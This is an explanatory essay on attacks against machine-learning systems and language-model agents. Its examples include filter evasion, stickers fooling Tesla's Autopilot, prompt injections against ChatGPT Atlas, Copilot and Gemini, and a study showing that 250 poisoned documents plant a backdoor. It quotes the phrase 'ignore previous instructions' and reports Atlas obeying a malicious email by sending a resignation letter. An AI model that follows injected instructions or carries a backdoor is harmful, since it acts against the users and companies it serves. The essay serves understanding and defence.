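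Two other researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, examined Proofpoint's email filter, which put its scores in the headers of messages. They collected enough scores to train an imitation of the filter, then used it to learn which words would improve a message's score. The flaw was listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which was unusual for a weakness in a model. The entry describes how an attacker could get better scores but doesn't establish how often malicious mail would have got through the whole product.

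The objection about access was therefore weak for these two products, because Cylance had to give its software to customers and Proofpoint was giving out information it could have withheld. The objection is stronger for a service that runs the model on its own machines and returns only a yes or no, because each extra query gives the company another chance to notice the attack. But the attack on PDFrate showed that an attacker may still be able to prepare most of the attack without querying the service.

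### A driver at the wheel

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, reported that three small stickers on the road had made a test car using Tesla's Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. Autopilot steers the car but requires the driver to stay alert. The researchers had broken into the car's computer to study the software, but someone who knew the result could have placed the stickers without touching a car.

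Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. Human oversight works well when there is time to think, as when Google's experts review a doubtful advertisement, but a driver may have only a second or two and is less likely to be watching closely after many uneventful hours. In February 2020 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Autopilot had steered a Tesla into a highway barrier in 2018, in a crash that killed the driver. The driver, probably distracted by a phone game, hadn't reacted. Nobody had attacked that car, but the crash shows why Tesla could not rely on drivers to stop an attack.

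The same month, the security company McAfee published a test of a Mobileye camera used in 2016 Teslas. A short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign made the camera read it as 85. With cruise control set to follow the limit, the car began to accelerate, and the test driver braked. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also confuse a person, and that the camera was meant to help a driver, not replace one. A person might well misread the 3 as an 8, but would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on such a road.

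### What the rest of the product does

Mobileye also said that fully self-driving cars would not rely on a camera alone but would also use maps and other sources of information. A map that lists the speed limit as 35 would make the strip of tape much less useful. This is the practitioners' argument about layers, which held up better than the others.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems that recognize road signs. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions but did not work as well against others. Overall success was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep signs in memory after detecting them.

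Suppose stickers hide a stop sign in 85 percent of video frames, and the car gets 20 independent looks at it. If a single correct reading is enough for the system to remember the sign, the attack succeeds only if it works all 20 times:

0.85²⁰ ≈ 4 percent

Successive frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher, but still well below 85 percent. The same memory could help someone who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign fools the camera in only 5 percent of frames and one reading is enough, it succeeds with a probability of

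1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

A layer that makes one attack harder can make another easier, and a company has to test the complete product to find out which it does. Cylance similarly argued that Skylight had found a way past only one component in certain circumstances, not a universal bypass. That may be true, but that component was supposed to recognize malware nobody had seen before.

### Already fixed

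Cylance corrected its online scoring and began sending customers an update within days. This supports the claim by Konstantin Berlin of Sophos that a security company can quickly block a published attack. Tesla pointed out that it had already fixed the flaw Keen used to break into the car when the researchers reported it. But that was an ordinary software flaw, and fixing it did not help Autopilot recognize lanes.

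A quick fix may also stop only the attack that prompted it. PDFrate's makers had proposed "vaccinating" the classifier by adding examples of an expected attack to its training data. Šrndić and Laskov tested this on their own copy of the classifier. It worked well against the expected attack, but accuracy on files from a different attack fell below 10 percent. Vaccinating the classifier with the new attack restored its resistance, so a defender who keeps up with attackers can still benefit.

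Owners of older equipment may not get a fix. McAfee found that the tape did not fool a newer Mobileye camera, and Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in new cars. According to McAfee, neither company planned to fix the problem in the 2016 models already on the road.

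## Did the early warnings foresee how today's systems fail?

Wagner and Soto predicted in 2002 that intruders would evade any machine-learning detector that became popular, but too few people adopted such detectors to test this. Language models provide a better test because they are widely used, and by 2025 companies were connecting them to email, web browsers and internal databases. They also test three other claims from the papers of 2002 to 2012: that a small share of bad training data can corrupt a system, that keeping a model secret does little to protect it, and that defences lag behind attacks.

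### Popular systems attract attacks

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and means planting instructions in text that a language model reads. In 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, noted in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that people regularly reported such attacks. David C also noted that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, ranked them first among the dangers to applications built on language models.

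In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. Several researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google document or a link could change what Atlas did, according to Fortune (2025). Brave, a rival browser company that had already found a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser Comet, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable.

These attackers were researchers, as were the people who found EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could send company data to the outsider. Microsoft knew of no customer harmed by the flaw.

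By that August, criminals had published tampered versions of Nx, a popular programming toolkit, with malware that instructed AI coding assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They didn't have to disguise these instructions, because the malware was already running on the computer and could enter them as if it were the user.

Wagner and Soto were right that popular systems attract attacks. Whether criminals routinely attack language models is less clear, because many of the best-documented cases are demonstrations. David C fears that a wave of real breaches will follow, as it did with SQL injection. Descriptions of SQL injection date from the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few of those sites had protected themselves. A company that judged the warning about SQL injection by its first five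 years would have thought it exaggerated.

### How little poison a language model needs

The 2008 attack on SpamBayes used 1 percent of the training messages. An attacker could hardly supply 1 percent of the text that trains a large language model, so these models seemed to become safer as they grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The researchers came from Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI company Anthropic and two universities. Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained larger models on more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

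The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the trigger caused an increase of more than 200.

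The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens each, so the attacker needed

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

This is 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the smallest model, and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion used for the largest. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that share would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

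SpamBayes behaved similarly if an attacker used a word that nobody else did. N_H(w), the number of legitimate messages containing the word, is then zero, so the formula gives a score of 1 whether there are a thousand other messages or a million. Clean text also rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model learns about the trigger. This is only an analogy, because a language model doesn't keep a table of word counts. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

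Kearns and Li's limit on the share of training data that can be corrupted before learning fails still holds. But their adversary wanted to raise the overall error rate, while a backdoor does not affect performance on ordinary inputs.

Two further experiments gave the same result. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they further trained Llama 3.1, a finished assistant, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

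These results don't prove that 250 web pages can corrupt a leading chatbot. Producing gibberish on command is a nuisance, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives companies' later safety training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, though nothing in the results suggests that size alone would protect them.

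An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be far more than enough. But companies filter what they collect, and a page that breaks off into random tokens should be fairly easy to recognize. The early researchers were right that a little poison can be enough, and backdoors can take even less than they warned. There is much less evidence that criminals have poisoned a leading model.

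### The applicant and the resignation letter

Prompt injection can be a form of evasion. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a language model to score job applications, and an applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The spammer who hid a list of reputable domains from Gmail's users, but not from its filter, had a similar idea.

The applicant's task is easier than that of Lowd and Meek's spammer, who needed thousands of queries to find good words, because the applicant can write a request in plain English. Paul Graham's argument that every user has different passwords doesn't apply here, since the same sentence may work on many companies' models.

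When a model can also take actions, an attacker can do more than change its verdict. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asks Atlas to write an out-of-office reply. While working on the task, Atlas reads a malicious email in the inbox and follows its instructions, sending a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

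Nobody lost a job, because OpenAI had found the attack itself, using a language model it trained by trial and error to attack Atlas. The model writes a hidden instruction, receives a simulation of how Atlas would respond, and revises the instruction several times before producing a final version. It found attacks that led Atlas through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained a new version of Atlas to resist them and released it to all users.

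This combines the simulated attacks that Biggio and Roli recommended with the quick responses that Facebook and Sophos relied on.

### Can anyone fix it?

OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully" solved and compared it to scams that target people. It advised users of its Atlas browser to stay logged out of websites when possible, give Atlas narrow tasks and check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email.

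The Decoder objected that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, because users can learn to recognize scams, but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for prompt injection. Although OpenAI described its own work on defences at length, the objection is partly fair, because users who approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests, much as drivers pay less attention in a car that steers itself.

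Other companies reported progress but didn't claim to have solved the problem. Anthropic tested its own browser agent in August 2025 and found that attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model, in a different test, and still called the remaining risk meaningful. Microsoft had found that marking outside text as data made injection harder. David C recommended such marking to reduce the risk, but warned against any product sold as a complete defense against prompt injection. Blocking phrases like "ignore previous instructions" doesn't work well, because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

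Even a low success rate can be too high if attackers can keep trying. Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers* reports on a contest in 2025 that offered $170,000 to people who could break AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by using other software. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Even the best model failed 1.5 percent of the time. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 46 attempts, because

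1 − 0.985⁴⁶ ≈ 50 percent

Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice the failures. David C advises companies to record what their models do because failed actions can reveal an attacker who is still practising.

Researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich designed a system called CaMeL to limit the damage. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted material. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data came from. Text in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan, though it can still supply false information for an existing step. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system.

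David C favours this kind of protection over attempts to make the model itself resist attacks. For example, he likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who emails a company can't make payments from its account, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The Record noted that the person who proposed one remedy admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C accepts that some jobs are unsuitable for a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

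Defences still lag behind attacks, as the early papers suggested they would. Limiting what a model may do looks more promising than trying to make it infallible, and a company can add such limits without solving the underlying problem.

### What secrecy is worth

Someone who hides instructions on a web page doesn't need the model's parameters or training data, and may not even know which model will read the page. This supports the early claim about secrecy more strongly than the 2005 experiments did, because the attacker in those experiments had to study one particular filter.

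Secrecy still has some value, though a company shouldn't rely on it as its only protection. OpenAI's attacking program can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, and the company expects this to help it find weaknesses before they do. Hiding the reasoning may also delay attackers, as Facebook's hidden blocks did.

### The theft from Binance

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, probably the largest theft of its kind. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes the attack, drawing on Binance's own report. In June an engineer on the company's wallet team installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.

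In September they offered a different engineer a fake job. After a video interview, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorizes transfers. They removed 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

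Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. "None of it required a model," he said of the other steps (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). He is right that those steps were not new. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* cites a researcher who said experts had warned for years about North Korean hackers' fake interviews. Segal also called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. But the malware in Nx had raised the same question a year earlier, with far smaller losses.

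It isn't clear what the AI tool contributed. Binance did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". The attackers may have injected instructions into something the tool read, which would be an attack on a learning system. They may also have used the tool as the first engineer could, with whatever access Binance had given it, which would be ordinary misuse of a stolen computer.

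The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026) reports that Binance later rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, but the company would have had good reason to do so in either case.

The company also admitted that the security software on the engineer's computer had not detected the malware. If that software used a classifier, this might have been the kind of evasion Biggio and colleagues demonstrated in 2013. But the malware was new, so a product that only compared files with known malware would have missed it too.

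Binance responded in part by expanding its use of AI to detect anomalous behaviour. This may help, but an intruder using an employee's computer and credentials already looks fairly normal, which was the problem Wagner and Soto described.

The theft is strong evidence for the practitioners' view that criminals prefer familiar methods. With billions of dollars at stake, the attackers could have afforded more sophisticated methods, but they relied on deceiving employees and stealing credentials for most of the attack.

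### What the early papers left out

None of the attacks in the early papers depended on mixing instructions with data, as prompt injection does, because the learning systems of the time didn't take instructions in words. An email could change the score a 2004 spam filter gave it, or change future scores if the filter learned from it, but the filter's instructions were in program code that the sender couldn't reach.

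The idea was familiar elsewhere in computer security. Programmers knew about SQL injection by the end of the 1990s, and in 1988 Norm Hardy had described the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its privileges. David C uses the same term for language models, but distinguishes them from ordinary confused deputies, which programmers can repair. A researcher in 2006 could have combined these ideas with the new work on learning systems, but would have had no product to apply them to.

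The early papers also studied systems that only classified their inputs. A spam filter can block a message or let it through, so the worst it can do is lose important mail or deliver something harmful. Atlas, by contrast, can write to a user's employer. Under the 2006 taxonomy, the attack behind the resignation letter would be exploratory, targeted and against integrity. That is correct, but the same description would fit a spammer who gets one advertisement delivered, because the taxonomy doesn't cover what a system can do after it makes a mistake.

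A company that followed only the early papers would therefore have tested whether altered inputs could fool its model, but might still have given the model access to its bank account. It would have done better to follow a computer security rule from the 1970s, that a program should have only the privileges it needs. The rule applies to the Nx attack and probably to Binance, whether or not anyone fooled a model.

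The early warnings weren't wrong, even though they missed some ideas. A model that reads job applications can still be accurate on honest ones but fail when an applicant tries to fool it.

### How companies changed course

In 2018 Microsoft set up a team to attack its own AI systems. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes notices about software flaws, warned that attackers could force wrong answers from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Such notices normally name a product and a patch, but this one covered a whole training method and had no patch. CERT instead recommended training and testing with adversarial inputs and adding other layers of defence.

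That October, Microsoft and the American research organization MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with help from 11 other organizations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. The matrix lists the steps an attacker may take against a learning system, in the format of MITRE's existing catalogue of how intruders behave. It also describes real cases, such as Tay and the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. Security analysts could now look up these attacks in a format they already used, which filled one of the gaps Kumar and colleagues had found in their interviews. MITRE has since expanded the matrix into a larger catalogue called ATLAS.

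Code Red had prompted a similar change for ordinary software, but no single crisis caused this one. The 2019 attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint had shown that researchers could defeat products on sale, and the interviews had shown how unprepared most companies were. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar led the interviews and also worked on the matrix, so a few determined people inside Microsoft probably mattered a good deal. All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so chatbots can't have started the change, but they gave many more companies a reason to join in. Google, for example, publicly described its AI red team in July 2023.

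Governments mostly offered advice. NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy keeps evasion and poisoning as its main categories for classifiers and adds prompt injection for models that generate text. David C's advice follows a European technical standard on AI security, which also covers more than the model itself.

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The attacks that companies must address, where appropriate, include data poisoning and adversarial examples. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

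The delay matters most for ordinary companies. OpenAI and Google already test their own products, and attackers give them plenty of reason to. A company that buys a model to screen applicants may have no customers who ask about hidden text, and it won't have this legal duty to consider it until the end of 2027.

### Which reports companies still reject

Companies no longer dismiss all such reports. Microsoft rated EchoLeak a critical flaw and listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In October 2025 Google started a reward program for people who show how hidden instructions can make its AI products act against a user, for example by unlocking the user's front door.

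Both companies exclude some attacks. Google doesn't pay rewards under this program for jailbreaks and asks people to report them through the product instead. Microsoft's rules for Copilot have excluded prompt injections that affect only the person who carries them out. This limit makes sense for a security program, since someone who tricks their own assistant hasn't broken into anyone else's account.

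The harder cases are attacks that work only after the user does something. In September 2025 the security company FireTail told Google that its assistant Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible characters, which an attacker could put in an email or a calendar invitation. Google declined to change anything because it regarded the trick as social engineering, meaning the deception of a person. This is a weak reason, because people can't be suspicious of text they can't see. FireTail found that the trick did not work on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, so Google could probably have stopped it without solving prompt injection in general.
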